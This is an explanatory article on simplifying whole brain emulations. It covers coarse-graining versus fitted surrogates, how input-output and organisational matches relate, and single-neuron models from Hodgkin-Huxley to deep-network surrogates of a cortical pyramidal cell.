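# Simplifying a brain emulation: replacing detailed modules with models that reproduce their behaviour, and what is lost

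## Brain emulation, modules and three kinds of match

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it on a computer so that it behaves in essentially the way the original brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom laid out the plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later researchers still base their arguments on it. Nobody has carried out the plan, even for a worm with 300 neurons. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (late 2025), Schons judged that no existing brain model was fully accurate biologically.

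Simulating a brain takes a lot of computation, and brains are hard to measure, so people who build brain emulations look for parts, called modules, that they can replace with simpler models. A module can be anything from one neuron to a whole region, provided it has a definite boundary that signals cross. If the simpler model sends the same signals out across that boundary as the original would have, the rest of the brain should carry on as before. How far that is true, and whether it is enough, depends on exactly what the simpler model has in common with the part it replaces.

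### Neurons and the signals between them

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its fast signals. A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Ion channels, protein pores that open and close, let charged atoms through and so raise or lower the voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, junctions where the spike releases a chemical (a neurotransmitter) into a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide. The chemical makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike.

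Most incoming synapses sit on dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input. The simplest models ignore the branches and add up whatever arrives. In real dendrites, signals on the same branch can amplify or suppress one another, so a single branching cell can act like a small network. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it possible that no point neuron, a model with no spatial extent, could reproduce this.

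Synapses also change. Some become stronger or weaker for a fraction of a second after heavy use. Others change for hours or years, and most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories through these longer changes. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, spread through the tissue and alter how whole groups of neurons respond. They affect mood, learning and perception. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of known neuromodulators at more than 200 in 2008 and expected it to rise. Glia, the cells around the neurons, were once thought to provide only support, but they also influence neural activity.

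A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Researchers have complete connectomes for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. A connectome made with an electron microscope shows the wiring but little of the chemistry, so researchers can't tell from it alone how strongly a given synapse acts or what makes a given cell fire.

### Emulation and simulation

Brain emulation research distinguishes simulation from emulation, though the words are interchangeable in everyday speech. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference in a footnote. Suppose a system has a state x(t), an update rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for inputs I, and outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, started in a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its update rule is also the same as f, up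 to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation therefore gets the right outputs by going through the corresponding inner steps.

Taken strictly, the definition would rule out brain emulation, because chaotic systems magnify even the smallest difference in starting conditions, and a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behaviour is then practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

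Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopted the same distinction, in which an emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably produce a false one, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

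They also define a minimal brain emulation, which requires a complete and verified connectome, neurons divided into compartments, synapses that can grow and disappear, and interacting neuromodulators. A network of point neurons doesn't meet this standard, however well it reproduces the brain's behaviour. The standard is a stipulation, though, and is slightly at odds with their admission, discussed below, that nobody knows which details a faithful emulation needs.

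In practice, replacing some modules with simpler models can produce a system that is an emulation in most places and a simulation in a few, which Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for. Software that emulates an old computer can hand the arithmetic routines to the host machine's own processor, which runs them faster with no noticeable difference to the user. To reproduce an analogue video effect from the same computer, the software may have to model the electronics in detail. A designer of brain emulations would like to know which parts of a brain resemble the arithmetic routines.

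### Eleven levels of detail

The 2008 roadmap ranks possible models by how much they represent, with higher numbers for finer detail. It adapts a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. From level 4 to level 9, each level keeps what the previous one represents and adds something. The right-hand column gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time, in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) per second.

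| Level | Name | What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing described at a high level, as in classic AI | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Each region as one functional unit, with its links to others | no estimate |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual neurons, their spikes and the state of their synapses | 10¹⁸ |
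| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in compartments of each cell | 10²² |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins are assembled | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10³⁰ |
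| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions and random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate |

The authors admit that these numbers are rough. (Multiplying their entries for level 4 actually gives 10¹⁹.) The size of the steps between levels matters most. Going from spiking point neurons to neurons with electrical compartments increases the computing power needed by a factor of about ten thousand.

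In an informal poll, the workshop's participants settled on levels 4 to 6 as sufficient. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll covered a small group of invited experts nearly twenty years ago, so it is evidence of little more than what informed people found plausible.

The poll rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In some systems, the large, slow quantities follow rules of their own, and a model can leave out the small, fast ones. They give the example of a laser, where a model can predict how the modes of light grow and decay without following single atoms. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because small eddies keep interfering with large ones. A model of the brain can be an emulation if it is built at a scale where finer detail stops mattering. They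 concluded that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such scale. They thought the cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simple model of its effect on signals would replace a model of its chemistry. They considered a cut-off at cortical minicolumns, which are small groups of neurons, less likely.

### Why simplify, and what nobody knows yet

One obvious reason to simplify a brain emulation is the amount of computation it needs. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly what a level 4 emulation of a human brain would need. Level 5 would take several thousand such machines, according to the 2008 estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory and the speed at which chips can exchange data now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

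Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes the largest attempt so far, a 2024 project in which researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of biological time. To make this feasible, the team cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain, and extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

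Missing data is the other reason, and Schons considers it the larger obstacle. Every extra variable in a model needs a value that somebody has to measure or infer. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that more detail requires more measurements, storage and computing, and that the time needed to fit the model climbs steeply because the variables interact. According to the 2025 report, nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution; the best figures are about 80 percent of the brain for larval zebrafish and half the neurons for *C. elegans*. Recordings also don't fully determine the model, because quite different settings of a circuit can produce the same activity. A model with fewer free parameters is sometimes the only one that the data can support.

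Zanichelli and colleagues describe the question of which biological details an emulation needs as central and unresolved. They list gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), specific proteins, glia and neuromodulators among the features whose importance is poorly understood, and say experts still disagree over whether modelling single neurons is enough or the model must include molecules. To show how uncertain this leaves the hardware needs of a human brain emulation, they cite the 2008 roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. Their own estimates cover only two simplified cases, point neurons and neurons with five compartments, and put both within reach of the largest present-day computing clusters. (The 2008 figure for level 5 assumed about ten thousand compartments per neuron.) They regard the question of detail as strictly empirical, to be answered by building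 models, comparing them with animals and seeing which omissions make the match worse. Linssen and Koene agree that no one can say in advance how much detail is adequate. They add that omissions that are harmless one at a time may interact, so testing each separately could underestimate their combined effect.

### Coarse-graining and surrogates

There are two different ways to replace a detailed module with one that needs less computation, and people often confuse them.

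Coarse-graining starts from the module's inner workings. Write x for the complete detailed state of the module at one moment, with every voltage and every channel. Write F for the detailed dynamics, so that F(x) is the state one time step later. Now choose a summary m(x), which throws most of the detail away; it might be the average firing rate of the neurons in the module. The summary is a good coarse-graining if there is a simple rule G, working on summaries alone, such that

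m(F(x)) ≈ G(m(x))

for the states that the module actually gets into. On the left, one runs the detailed model for a step and then summarises. On the right, one summarises first and runs the simple rule. If both routes arrive at nearly the same place, the discarded detail was not needed to predict the next summary, and one can drop F and run G instead. For a module with incoming signals u the condition becomes m(F(x, u)) ≈ G(m(x), u).

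Many natural summaries leave out information needed to predict the next summary. Suppose ten of a module's hundred neurons fire within ten milliseconds. The average rate is the same whether the ten spikes come together or spread out evenly. But if other neurons in the module fire only when several spikes reach them at once, synchronised spikes will set off more activity and evenly spread ones won't. Two detailed states with the same summary then lead to different summaries, so no rule G can give the correct result for both. The modeller has to add some of the missing detail to the summary, such as a measure of how synchronised the spikes are.

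The condition is also too easy to satisfy on its own. If m sends every state to zero, the rule "zero stays zero" works perfectly but describes nothing about the module. A useful coarse-graining must therefore also allow the module's outgoing signals to be recovered from the summary. Even then, a close match over one step does not guarantee a close match over a million, because small errors can build up.

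Sandberg and Bostrom's footnote fits this picture with one change. They asked for a one-to-one relabelling of states, which loses no information and so does not simplify the module. Replacing the relabelling with a many-to-one summary gives an emulation of the module at a coarser grain, where grain means the level of detail at which one compares two systems. Scale separation, where it exists, makes it likely that a good m and a simple G are available.

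To build a surrogate, the modeller collects examples of the module's inputs and outputs, picks a flexible formula (often an artificial neural network), and adjusts it until its outputs agree with the recorded ones. The surrogate may have many inner variables, but nothing in the procedure requires them to correspond to anything in the module.

Coarse-graining and surrogate modelling are easy to confuse because both replace a large, slow model with a small, fast one, and modellers usually check both by comparing outputs. Coarse-graining can also involve fitting, since modellers have to find the numbers in G. Inspecting a surrogate may show that its variables correspond to the module's own, but fitting does not guarantee that they will.

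The practical difference appears on inputs unlike the examples. Linssen and Koene compare two weather forecasts, one that extrapolates statistically from the temperature and rainfall of previous days and one that simulates currents in the atmosphere. The two may agree on an ordinary day, but Linssen and Koene expect the mechanistic one to cope better with weather unlike any on record. It may not, because a mechanistic model with badly measured parameters can do worse than a statistical one. Still, testing a surrogate against the original establishes their agreement only for the kinds of input tested.

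Surrogates are also limited by a shortage of data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a recent analysis of purely data-driven models suggests that, even for *C. elegans*, highly predictive ones would need almost ten times more recordings than now exist. Fitting the surrogate to a detailed model of the module avoids this problem, because the detailed model can generate as many examples as computing time allows, but the surrogate then inherits the detailed model's errors.

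### Three kinds of match

When somebody claims that a replacement "does the same thing" as the original, the claim could mean any of the following.

A *behavioural match* concerns the whole system. The person or animal with the replacement inside acts and speaks as the original would have.

An *input-output match* concerns one module. Given the same incoming signals, it sends the same signals out across its boundary, at the same times.

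A replacement has an *organisational match* with the original if, at some stated level of detail, the states between its input and output correspond to the original's and cause one another in the corresponding pattern. A successful coarse-graining has such a match at the level of detail of its summary, but a surrogate need not have one at any interesting level.

An organisational match implies an input-output match if the organisation is described in enough detail to determine the outgoing signals. It also implies a match at coarser levels of description, but not at finer ones. For example, if two systems correspond neuron by neuron, their average firing rates also correspond.

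Input-output match implies behavioural match, provided that everything outside the module is, at the moment of replacement, in the state it would have been in anyway. The new module then sends the same signals as the old one would have, so its surroundings move to the same next state and send the same signals back. The new module responds to those as the original would have, and the cycle repeats without a difference ever arising. The same reasoning applies to any number of modules replaced together.

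The argument is sound if two conditions hold, but real replacements may not meet them. First, the list of boundary signals must be complete. If a modeller counts only spikes, but the original module also released a neuromodulator into the surrounding tissue, the replacement can match every spike and still change the brain around it. Second, the replacement must reproduce the signals exactly. A spike that leaves the module a millisecond late may change what comes back, so that the module receives inputs the original never would have. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small differences can affect behaviour. Brains also work despite a lot of noise, so many small differences presumably do not. An approximate replacement therefore needs to be tested for its effect on behaviour, even if it closely matches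 the original module.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Behaviour can match even when a module does not, most simply because the module was idle. If the circuit that recognises one particular tune is replaced with something that never responds, nobody will detect the change until the tune plays. Two faulty modules can also cancel each other's errors. And a module can produce the same output as the original for every input while its internals are nothing like the original's, as a very small example shows.

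### A one-bit memory

A simple example is a module that stores a single bit. At each time step it receives one of three signals. "Set" makes the bit 1, "reset" makes it 0, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. The module then outputs the stored bit.

In tissue this could be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, so that whichever group is active keeps the other quiet and stays active itself. The detailed state x contains thousands of voltages. Let the summary m(x) be 1 if the first group is more active and 0 if the second is. The rule G changes the bit to 1 on "set", changes it to 0 on "reset", and leaves it unchanged on "hold". Provided the groups settle between steps, summarising the state and then applying G gives the same bit as running the neurons for one step and then summarising. A two-state machine is therefore a coarse-graining of the whole circuit, and running it takes very little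 computation.

Now suppose an engineer never looks inside. She records inputs and outputs and builds a table that lists the output for every possible sequence of the last ten inputs. With three possible signals at each step, the table has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries. The latest "set" or "reset" in a sequence decides the output, so she can fill in every entry except the one for ten "holds" in a row. The correct output for that entry depends on what happened before those ten inputs.

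If the three signals arrive at random and equally often, one missing entry in 59,049 is negligible. The table lacks the answer on average once in 59,049 steps, or about once a minute at one step per millisecond. A test of a thousand steps has less than a 2 percent chance of reaching the missing entry.

But a memory receives "hold" most of the time. Suppose the module and the table stay the same, but "hold" now comes with probability 0.9 at each step, and "set" and "reset" with probability 0.05 each. The chance that the last ten signals were all "hold" is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. In those cases the signals don't show which value was stored, so the table's output is wrong half the time. This gives an overall error rate of about 17 percent.

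Lengthening the table to cover 20 inputs takes about 3.5 billion entries and still leaves 12 percent of steps without an answer. Getting that share below 1 percent requires covering 44 inputs, which takes roughly 10²¹ entries. The two-state machine answers every step correctly and stores one bit.

So on evenly mixed signals the ten-step table passes the input-output test for nearly all practical purposes, but it fails the organisational test whatever the signals are, because it doesn't store the bit. Each ten-input sequence can be labelled with its latest "set" or "reset", but that label matches the stored bit only while the signal is among the last ten inputs. Once a "set" has dropped out of the last ten, the original still outputs 1, but the sequence no longer gives any basis for the label.

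Interfering with the two devices shows the difference more clearly. If an electric pulse flips the neurons' bit during a long run of "holds", the output stays flipped until the next "set" or "reset". Flipping the bit in the two-state machine has the same effect. The table has no stored bit to flip, and the effect of changing its record of recent inputs would disappear within ten steps.

Even a complete lookup table would not fully solve the problem. With an answer for every possible history and no other processing, it would match the module's outputs perfectly, but it would contain no bit that carries over from one moment to the next, and no test that uses only "set", "reset" and "hold" could reveal this. To cover a hundred steps, the table would need 3¹⁰⁰ entries (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) for the final step alone, which is one reason such tables appear in philosophers' arguments about minds and not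 in engineering.

The two-state machine corresponds to the neurons only at the level of one bit. If the real circuit loses its memory when the animal gets drowsy, because the level of a neuromodulator that kept the active group firing has dropped, the machine will still hold a 1. To reproduce the loss, the machine would need another variable, and the modeller would have to know to include it.

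## Simplified models of single neurons

A single neuron is the smallest module that modellers routinely simplify. They usually start from a detailed electrical model of the cell and judge each simpler version against it.

### The detailed model

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the voltage across a patch of nerve membrane, which they had worked out from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. The membrane holds charge like a capacitor, and ion channels let charge across it:

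C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL)

Here V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the current arriving from synapses or an electrode. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the conductance when every channel of that type is open, and each E is the voltage at which that current is zero. The variables m, h and n are the fractions of each type of gate that are open. Each has its own equation, such as dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V)n, where α and β are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close.

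These equations produce spikes without any rule about when to spike. A rising voltage opens sodium gates (m), and the sodium current raises it further. Slower sodium gates (h) then close, potassium gates (n) open, and the voltage falls.

A multicompartment model divides the whole cell into short compartments, each with its own voltage and channels. Neighbouring compartments exchange a current proportional to the difference between their voltages. Cable theory, which describes how signals spread and fade along a leaky cable, gives the strength of this coupling from the length and thickness of the branch. A model may have from a few compartments to thousands. If its branches have active channels, it can reproduce spikes that start in a dendrite and never reach the cell body.

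Modellers have to estimate the densities and rates of all these channels. They used to adjust these values by hand until the voltage traces looked right. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how automated methods replaced much of this work, beginning with genetic algorithms that search for values that make the model's spike rate and spike shape match recordings. As with whole circuits, a good fit doesn't show that the values are biologically correct.

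### Fewer variables

The Hodgkin-Huxley equations have four variables, and modellers can remove some of them with little loss of accuracy. *Finite-state Markovian surrogates for long-time neuronal state distributions and firing rates* (Wang, Tao and Xiao, 2026) uses two such reductions. The first treats the fast sodium gate m as if it reached its equilibrium value instantly, which leaves three variables. This is a coarse-graining, because m can then be calculated from the current voltage. The second also merges the gates h and n into one, leaving two variables.

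The Izhikevich model also has two variables, but it gives up the ion channels altogether:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Time is in milliseconds and v is the voltage in millivolts. The recovery variable u stands for all the slower processes that pull the voltage back down. When v reaches 30, the model records a spike, resets v to c and adds d to u. The four parameters are a (how quickly u changes), b (how strongly u follows the voltage), c and d. A large d makes each spike delay the next one. A high c leaves the cell close to firing again, which produces bursts. A modeller can imitate many of the firing patterns of real cells by choosing these four values.

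The leaky integrate-and-fire model keeps only the voltage:

τ dV/dt = −(V − Vrest) + RI

The term −(V − Vrest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage V towards its resting value Vrest. R is the membrane's resistance, so RI is the rise in voltage that a steady current I would eventually cause. The time constant τ sets how fast V responds. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V.

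In a cell with τ = 20 ms, a resting and reset voltage of −70 mV and a threshold of −50 mV, a steady current with RI = 25 mV brings the voltage to threshold after 20 × ln(25/5), or about 32 ms, so the cell fires about 31 times a second. With RI = 19 mV the voltage settles just below threshold and the cell never fires.

The model keeps firing at 31 spikes a second for as long as the current lasts. Many real neurons slow down under a steady current. An integrate-and-fire cell can't, because each reset returns it to exactly the same state. As with the one-bit memory, the modeller has to add a variable, such as Izhikevich's u, to reproduce the slowing.

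Zanichelli and colleagues give these costs per neuron, in arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time:

| Model | Variables | Operations per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 4 to 40 |
| Izhikevich | 2 | 10 to 40 with coarse time steps, hundreds or thousands with fine ones |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 4 or more | a few hundred to well over 1,000 |

Simulating 86 billion neurons at 40 operations per millisecond each takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 1,000 operations per millisecond each, it takes about 9 × 10¹⁶. If every neuron has a thousand compartments that each need 1,000 operations per millisecond, the total is about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or roughly the capacity of fifty machines like El Capitan. These figures exclude the synapses.

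The amount of computation the Izhikevich model needs varies widely because the model's behaviour can change with the time step. Getting accurate spike times may take nearly as much computation as the Hodgkin-Huxley model does. Studies that compare the models at equal accuracy disagree about which is the most efficient because they use different benchmarks and definitions of accuracy.

### Shrinking the tree

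Most of the computation in a multicompartment model comes from the number of compartments, so another approach keeps the channel equations and simplifies the branches. Other neurons mostly receive only the spikes that start near the cell body, so simpler branches are enough if every synapse still has the same effect on the cell body.

When the membrane has no voltage-dependent channels and the synaptic currents don't depend on voltage, a steady current Ij at synapse j changes the voltage at the cell body by RjIj, where Rj is the transfer resistance from that synapse. The effects of different synapses add up. (For changing currents, a function of time replaces Rj.) To preserve these effects, the modeller builds a simpler dendritic tree and attaches each synapse at a point with the same Rj.

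Wilfrid Rall, who introduced cable and compartmental models to neuroscience, showed that a single unbranched cylinder can sometimes replace a whole dendritic tree without changing the response at the cell body. The replacement is exact if two conditions hold. First, at every fork, the parent branch's diameter raised to the power 3/2 equals the sum of the daughters' diameters, each raised to the same power. Two daughters 1 micrometre thick would need a parent about 1.6 micrometres thick. Second, all the tips are at the same electrical distance from the cell body and end in the same way.

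Real dendritic trees meet Rall's conditions only roughly, and their membranes contain active channels. Amsalem and colleagues (2020) and Wybo and colleagues (2021) developed methods for reducing more realistic cells, again aiming to preserve the response at the cell body.

The voltages inside the branches are harder to preserve. A given current raises the voltage much more in a thin twig than in the thick cylinder that replaces it. This makes no difference if every synapse delivers a fixed current, but some synapses deliver more current when the voltage around them is already high. The cylinder can then respond correctly to each synapse alone but wrongly to several neighbouring synapses active together. Modellers can keep some of these effects by leaving a few compartments in place. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the view that two to five are often enough to capture the interaction between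 the dendrites and the cell body.

### A fly circuit with and without branches

In *Simulating extracted connectomes* (2017), Gornet and Scheffer tested how much a neuron's branches matter in a circuit with a known function. They used neurons from the medulla, a part of the fruit fly's visual system that contributes to detecting motion. Electron microscopy had supplied the exact shape of each cell but not working models of the synapses, so they built approximate models from what was known or estimated about how the synapses function. Like real T4 cells, the simulated T4 cells responded more to movement in one direction than in others.

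Gornet and Scheffer then compared versions of the model with different amounts of detail. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Simulating motion detection in the Drosophila visual system with connectome data*, a network with the full geometry took prohibitively long to run. One simpler version compressed the geometry, and another used a single node per neuron. The single-node version still detected the direction of movement. Gornet and Scheffer concluded that detecting direction doesn't depend on computation in the dendrites, in agreement with an earlier study by Gruntman, and that much simpler models may be adequate for medulla neurons. They described the simpler simulations as much faster and "accurate enough for many purposes".

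This is good evidence about one function, though somewhat weaker because Gornet and Scheffer had chosen the approximate synapses with the circuit's known function in mind. It doesn't show that every medulla neuron can be modelled as a single node, as the medulla has at least 100 cell types. In a later comparison described in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford University found that simulations based on the connectome largely predict what these cells respond to but don't always match recordings. Fly neurons are also far smaller than the large pyramidal cells of the mammalian cortex, so their branches have less room to act independently.

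### Replacing a neuron with a neural network

The models so far all start from an idea of how a neuron works. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London instead trained artificial neural networks to reproduce a neuron's outputs from its inputs. These networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using weights adjusted during training, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result.

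The first test of the method used an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) reproduced the neuron's behaviour almost perfectly from the last 80 milliseconds of input. In this case, the network was also organised much like the neuron. Its weights shrank exponentially for older inputs, and the neuron's time constant could be worked out from them.

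The main target of Beniaguev and colleagues was a published multicompartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron of the cortex. The model has 12 kinds of ion channel and a shape reconstructed from a rat neuron. They put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each segment of its dendrites, 1,278 synapses in all, and drove them with random spikes. The average rate of these spikes varied over periods of 10 milliseconds to a second, to cover a wide range of conditions. The simulated cell fired about once a second.

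The surrogate was a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to a sliding window of recent input at every time step. For each millisecond, it estimated the voltage at the cell body and the probability that the cell spiked. A convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units each gave a good fit, but fully connected networks did not. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are required.

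On data the network hadn't been trained on, its voltage estimates were typically off by 0.71 millivolts and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variance. Beniaguev and colleagues scored its spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen millisecond without one. The network reached 0.9911, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

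The cell fires once per second, so silent milliseconds outnumber spikes by 999 to 1. At that ratio, an AUC of 0.9911 means that, on average, the model gives about nine silent milliseconds per second of simulation a higher spike probability than it gives a real spike. To turn probabilities into definite spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold that lets through 0.2 percent of the silent milliseconds, or about two false alarms per second. Many of these may be harmless. The researchers point out that a prediction that puts every spike one millisecond late would score no hits and still be very good, so they also checked how closely the predicted and actual spikes lined up in time. The AUC alone is not enough to tell whether the surrogate could replace the cell in a working circuit.

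A further test removed NMDA receptors from the detailed neuron model. These are one of the two main kinds of receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate at excitatory synapses in the cortex. The other kind, AMPA receptors, open briefly whenever glutamate arrives. NMDA receptors pass much current only if the local voltage is already raised, and they stay active for tens of milliseconds, so the effect of one synapse depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. Once the NMDA receptors were removed, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units reproduced the neuron as well (AUC 0.9913) as a seven-layer network had with them present. The one-unit network that had matched the integrate-and-fire neuron was still not enough. Most of the extra depth was therefore needed because of NMDA receptors, and a smaller part because of the rest of the cell.

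The network reproduced a simulated pyramidal cell under random input, so the results apply to a living cell only as far as the simulation does. In the simulation, all synapses of one type had the same fixed strength, whereas synapses in a brain change with learning. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning would correspond to changes in the network's input weights, with the deeper layers fixed. They report that the trained network also handled inputs very different from its training data, though a later section describes surrogates that fail to do so.

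The surrogate ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation, but a rough count suggests that much of the gain came from suitable hardware. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. If each is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the network needs about 18 million operations per millisecond. The detailed model's 639 segments, at 1,000 operations each, would need about 640,000, or a few million with the extra channels. By this count the network does more arithmetic than the detailed model, but its operations are large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly.

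### The same job with a few thousand parameters

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound because a better design might need fewer parameters, and they released their data so that others could look for one. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) described a design about 200 times smaller.

A convolutional network has no memory and computes its output only from a window of past input. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead carries information forward in a set of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer takes the incoming signals and the current memory values and computes a candidate value for each unit. Each unit then moves part of the way from its old value to the candidate. A unit with time constant τ keeps a fraction e^(−Δt/τ) of its old value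 over a step of length Δt, so with τ = 25 ms it keeps about 96 percent per millisecond. The output is a weighted sum of the memory units.

On the same data, the ELM neuron exceeded an AUC of 0.991, the level Beniaguev's group had treated as good enough, with about 53,000 parameters. A standard recurrent network (an LSTM) needed 266,000. Most of the ELM neuron's parameters connect the 1,278 inputs to the hidden layer, so Spieler and colleagues tried first summing the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as if they sat on the same branch. This version needed only 8,104 parameters, and one with 45 branches and 15 memory units needed 5,329. Accuracy fell when they grouped synapses without regard to their true positions.

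Varying the design of the ELM neuron showed which features its fit depended on. The fit required between 10 and 20 memory units, far more than the one or two variables of the usual simple models. Time constants had to reach about 25 milliseconds. Performance dropped considerably without the hidden layer, which lets inputs interact. Leaky integrate-and-fire models fitted to the same data did worse than ELM neurons with only a few memory units.

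The branch version suggests that signals within a branch add almost linearly and that most of the interaction happens afterwards. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* summarises a similar, older account by Poirazi and Mel (2003), in which a pyramidal cell behaves like a two-layer network, with the dendrites as the hidden layer and the cell body as the output. The ELM neuron is still a surrogate, though. Spieler and colleagues say it can't explain mechanisms as a biophysical model does, and they didn't design its individual parameters to have a biological meaning.

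### Surrogates since 2022

Beniaguev's and Spieler's groups both fitted one simulated cell on its own. Others have tried using surrogates in circuits. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses work by Oláh and colleagues, who used artificial neural networks to speed up simulations of large cortical circuits made of realistic neurons.

Real neurons also respond somewhat differently when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. A detailed model gives the same response every time, so modellers imitate the variation with a collection of models that all fit the recordings well. *NOBLE* (2025) introduced a single network that covers the whole collection for each of two kinds of inhibitory neuron. It ran 4,200 times faster than the usual numerical methods, and its developers compared it with recordings from human cortex as well as with simulations. However,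 it predicts the response to a current injected through an electrode, which is a much simpler input than the one an emulation has to handle, spikes at a thousand synapses spread over a dendritic tree.

Two papers extend this work. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) models a whole cell type, defined by gene activity, rather than a single neuron. It warns that earlier surrogates may fit the time steps of their training data too closely. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) describes a network that learns the full range of likely voltage responses to a given current, so it can represent a cell that sometimes spikes and sometimes doesn't. The network learned from simulated neurons and is slower than NOBLE. The paper leaves populations of interacting neurons for future work, which is an important gap for emulation because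 in a circuit each surrogate's errors become part of the input to the others.

### Is a single neuron computationally simple?

Many researchers try to explain the brain's abilities by its connections and accept neuron models as simple as leaky integrators. Others think that individual neurons do a significant share of the computation. Among them, Beniaguev and colleagues argue that if one cortical neuron is equivalent to a deep network, then the cortex is a much deeper and more powerful network than its wiring diagram suggests. ELSC, their research centre at the Hebrew University, puts the equivalent of one cortical neuron at 600 to 900 artificial point neurons (*In the Spotlight*).

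That number depends heavily on the choice of network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the original network did nearly as well with four layers as with seven. The paper's four-layer version had 31 million parameters, mostly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1. The ELM neuron then matched the same cell with a few thousand parameters. The estimate has fallen by a factor of more than a thousand since 2020, so the size of a surrogate is a poor measure of a neuron's complexity. Even the smallest successful version of the ELM neuron, though, had 15 memory units and let the branches interact, which makes it more complex than a point neuron.

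People who favour simple neuron models can accept all this and reply that the brain may rarely use the complicated responses a cell is capable of. Random input shows what the neuron can do, and ELSC leaves open which of these capabilities the brain uses. In the fly's motion detector, the function survives without them. But random input could also make neurons look too simple. Beniaguev and colleagues spread it evenly over the dendritic tree, and if real inputs often arrive in clusters on one branch, dendritic effects will be more common than in their data. Recordings of which synapses are active together in a behaving animal would help to settle this.

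How far a neuron model can be simplified may also depend on the rest of the network. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports experiments with networks of ELM neurons, where the number of memory units per neuron can be changed without changing the wiring. The benefit of matching a network's connections to the structure of the sensory input depended on how complex its neurons were. If this holds for brains, wiring copied from a connectome may be less useful when the cells are replaced with point neurons.

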